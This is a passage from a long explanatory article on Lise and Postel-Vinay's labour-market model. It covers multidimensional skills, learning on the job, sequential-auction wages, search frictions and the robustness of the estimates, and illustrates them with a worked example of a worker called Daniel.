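| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 31.9 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.507 | 26.3 | 8.9 | 35.2 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.443 | 21.7 | 4.2 | 25.9 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.347 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 0.562 | 0.307 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

By the fifth year, the total loss has fallen to 6 percent of basic productivity, and Daniel's output has risen from 180.7 to 200.4. General efficiency also grows by about 0.2 percent a month, which would add about another 13 percent.

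Daniel has also lost most of his manual advantage. While he stays in the office, this only makes him more comfortable, but it would lower his output in a job that needs those manual skills. Suppose a workshop job requires exactly the skills he started with. He would initially have produced 216.9 there, more than in the office, and he presumably took the office job because no such offer had arrived. After five years in the office, he would produce only 186.4 in the workshop, 14 percent less than before and less than he now produces in the office. His comparative advantage has reversed without his intending it. If he took the workshop job now, his manual shortfall would halve about every 20 months.

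If Daniel had instead spent a year unemployed, his cognitive skill would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.477 and his manual skill from 0.6 to 0.414. He would then start the workshop job producing about 8 percent less than he could have a year earlier, almost entirely because of the lost manual skill. In the office job, he would still have more manual skill than he needed, but the small cognitive loss would widen his existing skill gap and raise the output penalty from 31.9 to 48.6. Which lost skill reduces a worker's output after unemployment can therefore depend on the next job.

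These figures depend on the draft's estimates, in which a cognitive shortfall causes a vastly larger loss than a cognitive excess. In the published article, Lise and Postel-Vinay estimate that the loss from a cognitive shortfall is more than twice the loss from an excess, a much smaller gap. The example therefore probably overstates the loss from shortfalls relative to excesses.

### Other accounts of learning at work

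Lise and Postel-Vinay let the speed of learning depend on the skill but not on the person. Manghi (2023), in *How Cognitive Skill Development Impacts Job Market Outcomes*, lets it vary between people as well. He divides skills into cognitive skill, meaning the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and applied skill, such as knowing how to draw up a balance sheet. People with more cognitive skill adapt faster to what their job requires. His evidence includes a long-running study of chess players in which the more intelligent players gained more from practice.

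In Manghi's model, cognitive skill is also valuable because it makes changing jobs easier. When he simulates schools that put more weight on cognitive skill, workers start out less productive but adjust more quickly, and the total value of matches rises. People who already had strong cognitive skills can end up with lower wages, because they learn fewer applied skills and gain little extra flexibility. He calibrates the model to Italian data from PIAAC, which does not track individuals over time, so how fast any one person learns is inferred.

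Workers may learn from their coworkers as well as from the job. In *Production and learning in teams*, Herkenhoff, Lise and colleagues (2019) estimate a model on US data that link workers to their employers. They find that people catch up with more knowledgeable coworkers and that less knowledgeable ones do not drag them down. If demanding occupations also tend to have knowledgeable staff, some of the learning that Lise and Postel-Vinay attribute to a job's requirements may come from coworkers. Unlike a job's requirements, knowledgeable coworkers can be in short supply, and Herkenhoff and colleagues conclude that the market gives less knowledgeable workers too few chances to work with them.

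Alternatively, relative abilities may hardly change. In a model by Christopher Taber and Rune Vejlin, which Lise and Postel-Vinay discuss, each worker has a fixed relative ability in every type of job, and experience adds only to general human capital. Daniel would then be as suited to the workshop after five years in the office as he was before. Lise and Postel-Vinay's estimates for interpersonal skill are close to this view, showing almost no adjustment over a working life.

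Shintaro Yamaguchi had earlier estimated a model in which skills change, using the same survey of workers. He found that skills grow faster in jobs where the tasks that use them are more complex. Growth in cognitive skill accounted for all the wage growth of high-school and college graduates, while growth in motor skill accounted for about half the wage growth of high-school dropouts. Lise and Postel-Vinay object that his model includes no source of rising wages other than skill growth. People also earn more by finding better jobs, and because his model leaves out job search, he may have attributed some of that gain to skills.

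### Practice or deliberate investment

In all versions of Lise and Postel-Vinay's model, workers gain skill as a by-product of work, which economists call learning by doing. Daniel never decides to study, and his skills adjust to the job he takes. In Ben-Porath's model, by contrast, workers deliberately give up current output to learn. They also do so in Carl Sanders and Christopher Taber's version of that model, which includes several skills and job search.

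Lise and Postel-Vinay note that Sanders and Taber's model is nearly a special case of their own, one in which output is the sum of each skill times its requirement and workers always receive a fixed share of the match surplus. Given the same distributions of skills and requirements, both models assign the same workers to the same jobs but predict different wages. The remaining difference is how skills grow, and Lise and Postel-Vinay call the two explanations "notoriously difficult to tell apart empirically".

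Learning by doing and Ben-Porath's theory are hard to tell apart because they make similar predictions. A worker in a job that rewards cognitive skill has a reason to invest in it and also gets more practice at it, so both theories predict that the skill will grow. Both can also produce wages that rise quickly at first and then level off, under learning by doing because the skill gap closes, and under Ben-Porath's theory because older workers have fewer years left to benefit from further study. Low starting wages don't separate the theories either. They could mean that new workers are giving up output to learn, but in Lise and Postel-Vinay's model new workers also accept low pay in return for the prospect of better offers. To separate the theories, one would want repeated skill tests and a record of the hours each person spent learning, and Lise and Postel-Vinay's data contain neither.

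The estimated rates may therefore reflect both practice and study. This matters little for describing how skills usually change in a given job, but it matters more when circumstances change what people choose to learn. If Daniel hears that software will take over most of his office work in two years, Ben-Porath's theory implies that he may start rebuilding his manual skill in the evenings. Under pure learning by doing, he cannot start until he has a job that uses that skill.

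## How workers find jobs, how wages are set, and where the market goes wrong

Daniel took the office job because no workshop had made him an offer. Lise and Postel-Vinay model this kind of luck with random search. Offers arrive at unpredictable times, at different average rates for unemployed and employed workers, and each is drawn at random from a fixed distribution of jobs. Workers can accept or refuse an offer, but they cannot direct their search toward jobs that suit them.

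In the August 2017 draft, unemployed men receive an estimated 0.33 job offers a month (λ₀) and employed men 0.17 (λ₁), so the average waits for an offer are about three and six months. Men in the data leave unemployment at a rate of about 0.25 a month, which implies they accept roughly three offers in four. About 2 percent of jobs end each month for reasons unrelated to the quality of the match. The average offer requires 0.29 in cognitive skill, 0.46 in manual skill and 0.25 in interpersonal skill. Manual and interpersonal requirements have a correlation of −0.42 across offers, so someone strong in both will seldom see a job that uses both.

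### An auction between two employers

The wage rule, which economists call the sequential auction, comes from *Equilibrium Wage Dispersion with Worker and Employer Heterogeneity* (Postel-Vinay and Robin, 2002). An employer that meets an unemployed worker has no rival, so it offers a contract just good enough for the worker to accept. When an employed worker receives an outside offer, the two employers bid against each other, and neither will bid more than the total value of its match with the worker. The worker therefore goes to the employer with the more valuable match and receives a contract worth the total value of the other match.

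Suppose unemployment is worth 100 to Daniel, counting all his future income at its present value, and his match with the office is worth 140. Three other employers then make him offers in turn. The table gives the value of each employer's match in brackets and ignores changes in his skills:

| Event | Daniel's employer afterwards | Value of his contract | His share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
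| The office (140) hires him from unemployment | Office | 100 | 0% |
| A shop (125) makes an offer | Office | 125 | 63% |
| A factory (170) makes an offer | Factory | 140 | 57% |
| A warehouse (130) makes an offer | Factory | 140 | 57% |

The shop cannot win Daniel, but its bid forces the office to improve his contract. The factory can outbid the office, so it pays 140 and keeps the other 30. The warehouse's offer changes nothing because Daniel already has a contract worth more than 130. In general, if P is the value of the winning match, P′ the value of the losing one and U the value of unemployment, the worker's share of the surplus is

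σ = (P′ − U) / (P − U).

Lise and Postel-Vinay assume that this share stays constant until the next successful renegotiation. Other assumptions, such as a constant wage, would change the timing of pay but not who works where, because workers move only when the new match is worth more in total.

Under this rule, two people with the same skills in the same job can earn different wages because one has had better outside offers. Losing a job also hurts workers more than it would if pay depended only on skill. If Daniel loses the factory job, he is back to 100, and an identical factory could rehire him for a contract worth 100. Only new outside offers would restore the difference, so retraining alone would not be enough.

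Postel-Vinay and Robin estimated their original model on French data linking workers to employers. Market imperfections accounted for about half of the variation in wages. Differences in workers' ability accounted for nearly 40 percent among highly skilled white-collar staff, but this share fell quickly to zero at lower skill levels. In that model, each worker has a single level of competence. Lise and Postel-Vinay replace this single level with a skill vector and keep the auction, which also appears in their published article.

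### What a match is worth

The value of a match to the worker and employer together satisfies

(r + μ + δ)P = f − c + δU + ẋ · ∇P.

Here r is the rate at which people discount the future, μ is the rate at which workers leave the labour market for good, and δ is the rate at which jobs end. The left side is the monthly return the match must yield to be worth P. On the right, f is output and c is the worker's discomfort from being over-qualified. The term δU reflects the chance that the job ends, which leaves the worker with U and the employer with nothing. The last term multiplies how fast each skill is changing (ẋ) by that skill's effect on the match's value, and adds up the results.

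The value of unemployment satisfies

(r + μ)U = b + ẋ₀ · ∇U,

where b is income while unemployed and ẋ₀ is the speed at which skills fade without a job.

The auction explains why neither equation contains an offer rate, even though workers get ahead through offers. If a weaker rival bids for Daniel, he stays, and the bid only redistributes value between him and his employer. If a stronger rival bids, he leaves with a contract worth P and his old employer gets nothing, so the two together still have exactly P. An unemployed worker also gains nothing at the moment of hiring, because the first contract is worth U.

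In the estimated version, b depends only on general efficiency, E, so U does not depend on the three specialised skills. The surplus then has an explicit formula. In it, the square of each skill gap shrinks at rate 2γₖ, and general efficiency grows at rate g. Writing ρ for r + μ + δ − g and adding up all future months gives

P − U = E × [(φ(y) − b)/ρ − Σ κₖ · shortfallₖ²/(ρ + 2γₖ) − Σ ωₖ · excessₖ²/(ρ + 2γₖ)].

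The first term is the surplus from a perfectly matched worker. The second subtracts the discounted loss from being under-qualified, which depends on the rates of learning, and the third subtracts the loss from being over-qualified, which depends on the rates of forgetting. Both losses are smaller when the gap closes faster.

With the draft's estimates, ρ is about 0.028 and b is 108.4. If Daniel (E = 1) matched the office job perfectly, the surplus would be 3,722. His cognitive shortfall reduces it by 725 and his manual excess by another 208, leaving about 2,790. If his skills never changed, the two gaps would reduce the surplus by about 1,810 instead of 930.

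The formula leaves out what Daniel's fading manual skill would have been worth to a later employer.

### Why workers accept lower pay for a job that teaches

Combining these values gives the wage:

w = σf + (1 − σ)(b + c) − λ₁ × (expected gain from an outside offer) − (1 − σ)(ẋ − ẋ₀) · ∇U.

The first two terms cover the present: the worker receives a share σ of output, plus a share 1 − σ of the income given up by working and of the discomfort of being over-qualified. The third term lowers the wage because the job puts the worker in a position to attract rival bids, which can raise pay later. Someone just hired from unemployment has a σ of zero and the most to gain from the next bid. Lise and Postel-Vinay write that such workers "buy their way" onto the job ladder with very low starting pay. They exclude the first simulated wage after unemployment from their wage regression, because the wage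 jump that follows the first outside offer could bias their estimates of learning.

The last term concerns learning. A job builds or preserves skills that would fade in unemployment. If those skills would leave the worker better off in a later spell of unemployment, the worker accepts a lower wage in return. In the estimated version this term is zero, because the value of unemployment does not depend on a worker's specialised skills.

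Even so, workers in the estimated model accept lower pay at first for a job where they learn, because they receive a share of a surplus that will grow. After five years in the office, Daniel would produce 200.4 there and 186.4 in the workshop. Yet by the formula above, his match with the workshop has a surplus of about 3,555, compared with 3,440 for the office, because his manual skill would recover quickly. He would therefore move if the workshop made him an offer.

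His share of the workshop surplus would be 3,440/3,555, or 97 percent, and his starting wage would be at most 184. If earlier bids had raised his office wage to his full output, he would take a pay cut of at least 8 percent, and his wage would then rise as he relearned the work.

### Gains that go to the next employer

When the factory in the table hires Daniel away from the office, the move creates 30 in new value and the factory keeps all of it. Daniel and the office therefore had no reason to take that gain into account when they formed their match. From society's point of view it still matters, whoever receives it. Lise and Postel-Vinay write the social values, marked with a star, as

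(r + μ + δ)P* = f − c + δU* + ẋ · ∇P* + λ₁ × (expected gain from a better match),

(r + μ)U* = b + ẋ₀ · ∇U* + λ₀ × (expected gain from finding a match).

The new terms at the end are the gains that go to future employers.

Some of those gains come from skills learned in the current job. Suppose the office teaches Daniel cognitive skill that a consultancy will later use more intensively. To hire him, the consultancy has to pay what he is worth to the office, including what the extra skill adds there, but it doesn't have to pay for the additional value the skill has at the consultancy. The office can't charge the consultancy for that value either, so Daniel and the office undervalue jobs that prepare people for better ones.

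If skills never changed, moves between jobs would be efficient. The offer rate λ₁ is the same in every job, so the ignored gains shrink the difference in value between two jobs but never reverse their order. Moves out of unemployment would still go wrong. Without learning, a worker and employer form a match whenever f − c is at least b. Subtracting one social value from the other shows that society should require

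f − c ≥ b + (λ₀ − λ₁)G,

where G is the average gain that an offer brings to an unemployed worker, counting refused offers as zero. Taking a job cuts the flow of offers from 0.33 to 0.17 a month, and the worker and employer ignore that loss. If G were 100, a job would have to beat unemployment by 16 a month to be worth taking, but people would accept anything that beat it at all. The result depends on the offer rates. If employed people received offers just as often, acceptance would be efficient, and if they received more, people would refuse too many jobs.

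Learning has the opposite effect, because a job slows or reverses the skill loss that occurs during unemployment. Part of that benefit goes to later employers, so unemployed workers have too little reason to accept a job offer. Which effect is larger cannot be determined from theory alone.

### How much better could a planner do?

In the 2017 draft, Lise and Postel-Vinay simulate a planner who decides which offers workers accept, so as to maximise total social value, but who faces the same offer rates and risk of job loss as the market. The planner moves people out of unemployment at a markedly lower rate than the market does, because the search opportunities workers lose by taking a job outweigh the skill they lose by staying unemployed. The planner also moves people between jobs less often, because workers in the market are too eager for jobs with a high immediate gain and little left to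 learn. By this standard, the market has too much hiring, too much turnover and too little unemployment.

The planner raises output, net of utility costs, by only one to two percent, mostly early in careers. The same draft estimates that search frictions as a whole cost about 40 percent of output. Workers in the model choose nearly optimally among the offers they get, and most of the loss occurs because good offers are scarce.

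The conclusion that unemployment is too low calls for more caution than the finding that the gain is small. Everyone in the model is indifferent to risk, and unemployment hurts them only through lost income. The planner also takes offer rates as given, so the experiment cannot show whether employers create too few jobs. The experiment appears in the draft, but the October 2018 version replaces it with a study of what determines workers' career output. The abstract of the 2020 article describes a breakdown of lifetime output and does not mention a planner. Lise and Postel-Vinay had also changed the output function by then, so the gain might no longer be one to two percent with the later estimates.

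Worker bargaining power would shrink the problem further. In the draft, employers hold all of it. Suppose instead that workers can secure a fraction β of the difference between the winning and losing matches:

contract value = P′ + β(P − P′), where P is the winning match and P′ the losing one.

With β at 0.2, Daniel's contract at the factory would be worth 140 + 0.2 × 30 = 146. He would then receive part of the gains from future moves, and would consider them when choosing his current job. If β were 1, workers would receive the whole gain and the market outcome would match the planner's. Lise and Postel-Vinay therefore describe the planner's improvement as an upper limit on what policy could achieve by correcting these decisions.

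Estimates of β, workers' bargaining power, suggest that many workers are close to the draft's extreme case, in which they have none. In *Wage Bargaining with On-the-Job Search*, Cahuc, Postel-Vinay and Robin (2006) found no significant bargaining power among workers with low and intermediate skills, and modest bargaining power among highly skilled workers. Competition between employers did more than bargaining to raise wages above the income people would have out of work. If these estimates are right, less skilled workers are the most likely to choose jobs without considering where those jobs lead.

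### Models in which every job is open

Economists can also explain careers without any search frictions. Yamaguchi (2012), in *Tasks and Heterogeneous Human Capital*, assumes that workers can choose any occupation every year. He estimates his model on 2,417 men from the NLSY79, with two skills, cognitive and motor. With x for skills and y for the complexity of an occupation's tasks, the wage is

ln w = p₀ + Σ p₁ₖyₖ + Σ (p₂ₖ + p₃ₖyₖ)xₖ + η,

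where η is a random shock or measurement error. The product of skill and complexity makes the two complementary. One standard deviation more cognitive skill raises the log wage by 0.74 in an occupation at the 90th percentile of cognitive complexity, and by 0.65 at the 10th percentile.

Skills change from year to year according to

xₖ(next year) = Dₖxₖ + aₖ + A₁ₖyₖ + (learning ability) + εₖ.

Each skill loses a little under 10 percent a year through D, grows faster in more complex work, and receives a random shock ε. Unlike in Lise and Postel-Vinay's rule, a worker can keep learning past the level the job requires.

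Since every occupation is available to workers in Yamaguchi's model, much of the movement between occupations comes from random shocks to their skills and to their taste for complex tasks. The skill shocks are large compared with what workers learn on the job. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of cognitive complexity adds about 0.05 standard deviations of cognitive skill in a year, whereas the shock to that skill has a standard deviation of about 0.39. Yamaguchi attributes about 35 percent of the variation in log wages 10 and 20 years into a career to differences present at the start, and the rest to shocks along the way. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's model, the only shocks to employed workers are job loss and job offers. This makes it easier to say why someone moved, but the model allows for fewer possible reasons.

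Taken literally, a model with no frictions predicts that people change occupation every year. Yamaguchi prevents this by giving workers "work habits", which make it unpleasant to enter an occupation unlike their previous ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *Formation of Heterogeneous Skills and Wage Growth* (2009), he describes the habits as a sort of search friction and concedes that occasional job offers would be more realistic. He uses habits because they make the chosen occupation a linear function of skills, past work and taste shocks, which lets him treat each occupation a man chooses as a noisy signal of the man's skills.

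This simplification matters most for people who lose their jobs. Yamaguchi calculates that an average college-educated worker with ten years' experience would lose 13 percent of his wage by moving from the 90th to the 10th percentile of cognitive complexity. A high-school dropout making the same move in motor complexity would lose 12 percent. But neither would have to move so far in the model, because all occupations remain open and everyone works full time. With search frictions, a displaced worker may take such a job because he has no better offer, and employers' past bids for him no longer raise his wage.

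Lise and Postel-Vinay's model leaves little room for differences in workers' tastes. In it, someone who takes a pay cut must be moving to a match with a higher total value, perhaps because he will learn there. Taber and Vejlin treat pay cuts as evidence that workers value things about a job other than the wage. In *Labor Market Matching, Wages, and Amenities*, Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) combine search frictions with such preferences in one model. Using Swedish administrative data, they find that workers differ substantially in which firms they prefer, and that the non-wage features of jobs contribute a great deal to differences in pay. Some of the job choices from which Lise and Postel-Vinay infer how fast workers learn and forget skills may therefore reflect taste.

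## What the estimated model says about skills, sorting and lost output

Lise and Postel-Vinay estimate their model by simulating careers and adjusting the parameters until the simulated careers resemble real ones, a method called indirect inference. In the August 2017 draft, they simulate 35,400 men, 20 for each man in their sample, over 25 years. Each month, a simulated man may lose his job or receive an offer, and his skills move a little towards what his job requires.

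They choose 32 parameters to make the simulated men match the real ones as closely as possible. They compare the two groups on how often they leave unemployment and change jobs, what their jobs require at six points in the first 15 years, how closely those requirements follow their initial skills, and how wages vary with skills, requirements, schooling and experience. The fit is good on the whole. In a regression of log wages, for example, the coefficient on cognitive requirements is 0.66 in the data and 0.65 in the simulation. The fit is worse for time spent in one job, because simulated wages rise with it about two and a half times as fast as real wages do.

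### How wages and job choices reveal the parameters

The productivity of each type of job can be inferred from wages. Under the auction, outside offers can push a worker's wage up to the value of his output but no further. Among men with the same general efficiency, the highest wage in a type of job therefore equals the value of what a perfectly matched worker produces there.

The estimates of the mismatch penalties come from the jobs that unemployed men take. A match goes ahead only if its surplus is positive, so for men with given skills, some jobs are acceptable and others are not. If men who are 0.2 short in manual skill take a certain kind of job and men who are 0.2 short in cognitive skill never do, the cognitive penalty must be larger.

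This comparison alone cannot separate the size of a penalty from the speed of learning. Each penalty for a shortfall enters the surplus formula as κ/(ρ + 2γ), so a large penalty that fades quickly can rule out the same jobs as a small one that lasts. Lise and Postel-Vinay therefore also compare men who started with the same skills but have since had different careers.

In practice, they match averages and correlations instead of tracing these boundaries directly. They report that the fit clearly worsens as the parameters move away from their estimated values. That check only covers parameters near the estimates, so a quite different set might fit about as well.

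### What each skill is worth and how fast it changes

In the published article, as in the drafts, Lise and Postel-Vinay find that cognitive skill has by far the highest return and changes slowly. Manual skill has a moderate return and changes quickly, and interpersonal skill has a slightly higher return than manual skill. Leith's (2020) summary of the article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Assessing multidimensional worker skill levels and their allocation*, adds that interpersonal skill is essentially fixed over a working life. Mismatch in cognitive skill costs roughly ten times as much as mismatch in manual or interpersonal skill.

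The 2017 draft gives a similar ranking, with these figures:

| August 2017 draft | Cognitive | Manual | Interpersonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic productivity gained per unit of requirement | 119.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| Surplus lost if under-qualified | 128.8% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| Surplus lost if over-qualified | 2.1% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| Years to close half of a shortfall | 7.5 | 1.7 | 55.8 |
| Years to lose half of an excess | 16.6 | 1.9 | 99,424 |

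The surplus figures are for a job with average requirements and a gap equal to one standard deviation of the requirements across jobs on offer. A loss above 100 percent means the worker and employer are better off apart.

A cognitive shortfall therefore keeps people out of jobs, whereas a manual shortfall mostly makes them less productive for a while. By the draft's estimates, if a worker in a job with average requirements falls short in only one skill, a cognitive shortfall of 0.19 eliminates the surplus. Having no manual skill would reduce it by only about 40 percent, and having no interpersonal skill by about 14 percent.

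Skills also affect general efficiency, which raises output in every job. Moving from the bottom to the top of the initial cognitive skill scale is associated with about 80 percent more general efficiency. The same move in interpersonal skill is associated with about 40 percent more, so much of the value of interpersonal skill may come from this general effect rather than from meeting a particular job's requirements. For initial manual skill, the move is associated with 11 percent less. Of these three estimates, only the cognitive one is more than two standard errors from zero. A year of schooling adds 2 to 3 percent to general efficiency, far below the usual 10 percent return. But the skill scores already capture part of the value of schooling, because more educated people also tend to have higher cognitive and interpersonal scores.

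The versions differ most on over-qualification. In the draft, Lise and Postel-Vinay write that being under-qualified in cognitive skill is "several orders of magnitude" more costly than being over-qualified, but the penalty coefficients in their table, 3,188.5 and 42.7, differ by a factor of only about 75. In the published article, which has a different output function, they put the cost of under-qualification at more than twice that of over-qualification. The article's figure should take precedence. An accountant in a job that needs little cognitive skill wastes almost nothing by the draft's estimates, but by the article's estimates the waste could be nearly half as large as the loss from an equally large skill shortfall.

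### The best job for a given worker

A worker's best job requires somewhat more than he can already do, and the surplus formula shows how much more once learning counts. If a worker is short in skill k, raising the job's requirement slightly adds αₖ/ρ to the surplus through higher basic productivity. It also subtracts 2κₖ(yₖ − xₖ)/(ρ + 2γₖ), because the shortfall grows. The surplus is highest where the two are equal:

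yₖ − xₖ = (αₖ / 2κₖ) × (ρ + 2γₖ) / ρ.

The first factor is the gap that maximises output today. The second factor allows for learning and is larger the faster the worker learns. With the draft's estimates, this second factor is 1.6 for cognitive skill, 3.4 for manual skill and 1.07 for interpersonal skill. The best job therefore requires about 0.03 more cognitive skill than the worker has, 0.20 more manual skill and 0.16 more interpersonal skill.

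The manual and interpersonal gaps are similar in size for different reasons. A worker can tolerate a large manual gap because he will soon close it, and a large interpersonal gap because it does little harm, even though he will probably never close it.

Daniel, who started with skills of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, would do best in a job that requires 0.53, 0.80 and 0.46. On his first day there, he would produce 214, slightly less than the 217 in the workshop that needs exactly the skills he has. After two years, he would produce 230, not counting growth in general efficiency. The surplus would be about 4,280, compared with 3,870 in the workshop and 2,790 in the office job he actually took. But he might wait a long time for such an offer, because jobs that require a lot of manual skill usually require little interpersonal skill.

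These gaps depend on the draft's output function, and the article's would give different ones.

### How workers and jobs line up over a career

In the draft's simulations, sorting is positive in all three skills after one year of work and tighter after fifteen. Workers move to jobs that suit them better, and their skills adapt to the jobs they hold. After fifteen years, sorting is tightest in manual skill, which adapts quickly, and loosest in interpersonal skill, which hardly adapts. On average, workers gain cognitive skill and lose manual skill over this period.

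Early in their careers, men are better matched in cognitive than in manual skill. In their first jobs, the correlation between a man's skill and the job's requirement is 0.48 for cognitive skill and 0.18 for manual skill. This is consistent with the penalties, since a worker who has to accept a poor match in one skill is better off if that skill is manual. Many workers in the simulation have more cognitive skill than their jobs require, and very few have much less.

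How much of the tightening happens in real careers is uncertain, because nobody tested these men's skills again. The data can only be used to relate initial skills to later jobs, and in the February 2015 draft Lise and Postel-Vinay report that this relationship barely changes. The correlation for cognitive skill is 0.50 in the first five years and 0.47 after fifteen to twenty, and for manual skill it goes from 0.39 to 0.41. Their explanation is that workers find jobs that suit them better while their skills drift away from where they started, and the two effects offset each other. That is plausible, but the correlations would also be flat if sorting did not improve and skills did not change. The better evidence for improvement is that men change jobs less often as they gain experience, as one would expect if they were settling into suitable work, although people also have other reasons to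 move less as they get older.

The gain in cognitive skill has some support in the data, since the average cognitive requirement of men's jobs rises with experience. The loss of manual skill is harder to explain. In the 2017 draft, Lise and Postel-Vinay attribute it to workers seeking cognitively demanding jobs, which they say tend to require little manual skill. But in the same draft they estimate a correlation of 0.16 between cognitive and manual requirements across job offers, so cognitively demanding jobs require slightly more manual skill, if anything. The explanation fits their 2015 estimates, in which the correlation was −0.63, and they may have kept the passage when the numbers changed.

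Lise and Postel-Vinay also changed their description of what employers want. In the 2017 draft, employers look for specialists with a lot of either cognitive or manual skill. In the October 2018 version, they instead find that job offers cluster around manual requirements of 0.5 to 0.6 and cognitive and interpersonal requirements of about 0.2. Most jobs on offer would then require moderate manual skill and little cognitive or interpersonal skill, which would explain why so many new workers have more cognitive skill than they can use.

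### The cost of search frictions and of a poor first job

To measure how much output is lost to search frictions, Lise and Postel-Vinay use the 2017 estimates to simulate careers without them. If workers could choose any job each time an offer arrived, with offers no more frequent than before, long-run output would rise by about 35 percent. If they could also move at any moment, the total rise would be about 40 percent. Getting the wrong offers therefore seems to reduce output much more than getting too few. Lise and Postel-Vinay acknowledge that the simulations don't fully separate the two effects, because workers who can always choose their favourite job accept every offer and so change jobs far more often than real workers do.

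There is a bigger problem with the 40 percent figure, which is that any number of workers can hold the same type of job. Without frictions, the best gap between requirement and skill becomes

yₖ − xₖ = (αₖ / 2κₖ) × (1 + γₖ / (r + μ − g)),

or about 0.3 for manual skill. At the draft's learning rate, a gap of that size adds about 0.01 to a worker's manual skill every month. A worker who starts at 0.5 would reach 0.7 in under two years and would then approach the top of the scale. Eventually nearly everyone would hold a job with the manual requirement of an aircraft mechanic, whatever else the job involved. Moving from the average manual requirement to the highest one adds about 29 to basic productivity, or 14 percent of what a mid-range job produces. A good part of the estimated gain may therefore come from promoting everybody into jobs that could not exist in such numbers, and not from ending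 mismatch.

In a more modest experiment, Lise and Postel-Vinay start each new worker in the job with the highest surplus for him. After that, he faces the ordinary market and may lose that job or find another. The discounted value of his career output rises by 13.8 percent on average, and by 8 to 22 percent depending on his initial skills. The gain is larger for people who start with more manual or interpersonal skill, but it does not rise steadily with cognitive skill.

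A small part of this gain comes from avoiding unemployment, since about 30 percent of new workers in the data have no job at first. The discount rate of 10 percent a year also gives early-career income a large weight. At that rate, the first ten years account for about 61 percent of the present value of a constant income that lasts forever.

Lise and Postel-Vinay compare their result with research on people who finish college in a recession. Lisa Kahn found that Americans who graduated in the worst conditions earned 1 to 20 percent less each year than those who graduated in the best. In Canada, Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues put the average cumulative loss from a typical recession at 5 percent after ten years. The draft's average of 13.8 percent is not out of line with these figures, since its benchmark is an ideal first job, which is better than what most people find even in a boom. For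 the same reason, Lise and Postel-Vinay regard the 13.8 percent as an upper bound.

### Luck, ability and lifetime output

In the article, Lise and Postel-Vinay ask why some people produce so much more over their careers than others. They define career output from time t onwards as the expected value of

Q = ∫ [ℓ(f − c) + (1 − ℓ)b] × e^(−(r + μ)(s − t)) ds,

where the integral runs over all future dates s, and ℓ is 1 when the person is employed and 0 when he is not. A person thus contributes his output minus any discomfort while employed, and his unemployment income otherwise. They then divide the variation in Q between what people bring to the labour market, including abilities that no test measured, and career shocks, which are the job offers and job losses that happen to them later.

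Lise and Postel-Vinay use this exercise to show where a model with one skill goes wrong. Leith reports that, compared with the full model, the one-skill model gives too much weight to unmeasured ability and too little to career shocks.

An example shows why. Two workers both have Anna's original scores of 8 for cognitive skill and 2 for manual skill. One gets a job that requires 8 and 2, and the other gets a job that requires 2 and 8. In a one-skill model that averages the scores, they are equally skilled people in equally demanding jobs, yet one produces far more, and the difference may last for years. The model can't explain the difference, so it looks like a difference in unmeasured ability.

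The estimation method probably strengthens this effect. In the 2017 draft, Lise and Postel-Vinay first estimate the model as if unmeasured ability did not vary, then calculate how much it must vary to reproduce the observed spread of wages. A model that leaves out most mismatch explains less of that spread, so the estimated variation in unmeasured ability is larger.

The distinction matters for policy because better job placement can undo some bad luck but cannot change fixed ability. However, career shocks include more than luck. If two men with the same skills end up in different jobs because they like different things, the difference is still a career shock in the model.

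### Where the estimates are weakest

All versions use the same survey and occupation database, so comparing them shows which results are sturdy:

| | February 2015 draft | August 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between initial cognitive and manual skill | −0.79 | 0.46 |
| Coefficient of log wages on interpersonal requirement | −0.17 | 0.38 |
| Penalty coefficient for a cognitive shortfall | 242 | 3,189 |
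| Years to close half of a cognitive shortfall | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Years to lose half of a cognitive excess | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| Years to close half of a manual shortfall | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Years to lose half of a manual excess | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Manual skill changes within a couple of years in both drafts, while cognitive skill takes many years to change. Shortfalls in cognitive skill reduce output the most, but the exact size of that loss and the speed of cognitive learning are much less certain.

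The change in the first row is the most worrying. In the earlier draft, men with strong cognitive skills usually have weak manual skills, while in the later one they are usually strong in both. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) collects estimates from several studies, including the published article, and puts the correlation between cognitive and manual skill at roughly −0.4 to 0.1. Both drafts fall outside that range. If the true correlation is negative, most workers are specialists and there is more to gain from matching them carefully to jobs. If it is strongly positive, some workers are better at nearly everything, and general efficiency matters more.

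The estimates of forgetting also conflict with experiments on memory. Econlib (2016) describes a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, who found that people lose physical skills more slowly than cognitive ones when they stop practising. In the 2017 draft, manual skill fades almost nine times as fast as cognitive skill. The findings may differ because the meta-analysis covers specific tasks that people had trained for, whereas the model's cognitive score is closer to general mathematical ability. Its manual score mostly reflects knowledge of machinery, which people may forget much like other knowledge. The model therefore does not show that a carpenter loses half of his dexterity in two years.

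The results may also not apply to other workers, because the sample contains only men who were young in 1979. The estimated learning rates would be too fast for many mothers if shorter hours slow their learning. The value of skills has also changed since 1979. Navarini (2026), in *Changes in Returns to Multidimensional Skills across Cohorts*, finds that direct returns to social skills rose by 6 percentage points between recent German cohorts, so a model estimated on younger workers might give interpersonal skill a larger role.

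The model assumes that all workers with the same employment status receive job offers at the same rate, whatever their age. Lise and Postel-Vinay attribute most of the model's errors about job changes to this assumption. Simulated workers change jobs too often late in their careers. The estimated offer rate for employed men is about 40 to 50 percent of the rate for unemployed men, depending on the version of the model, which Lise and Postel-Vinay consider high for the United States. If the true rate is lower, people stay in poor matches for longer, and the losses from a poor first job are larger than the draft suggests.

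The assumption that offers are random matters even more. *Multi-dimensional heterogeneity and mismatch*, a study with several skills per worker, assumes instead that people search for particular jobs, which is surely closer to how most people look for work. If workers can already avoid most unsuitable offers, less of the 35 percent gain from choosing jobs freely is still available. But the mismatch in the data would then need another explanation, such as a shortage of suitable jobs, workers' tastes, or mistakes about their own abilities.

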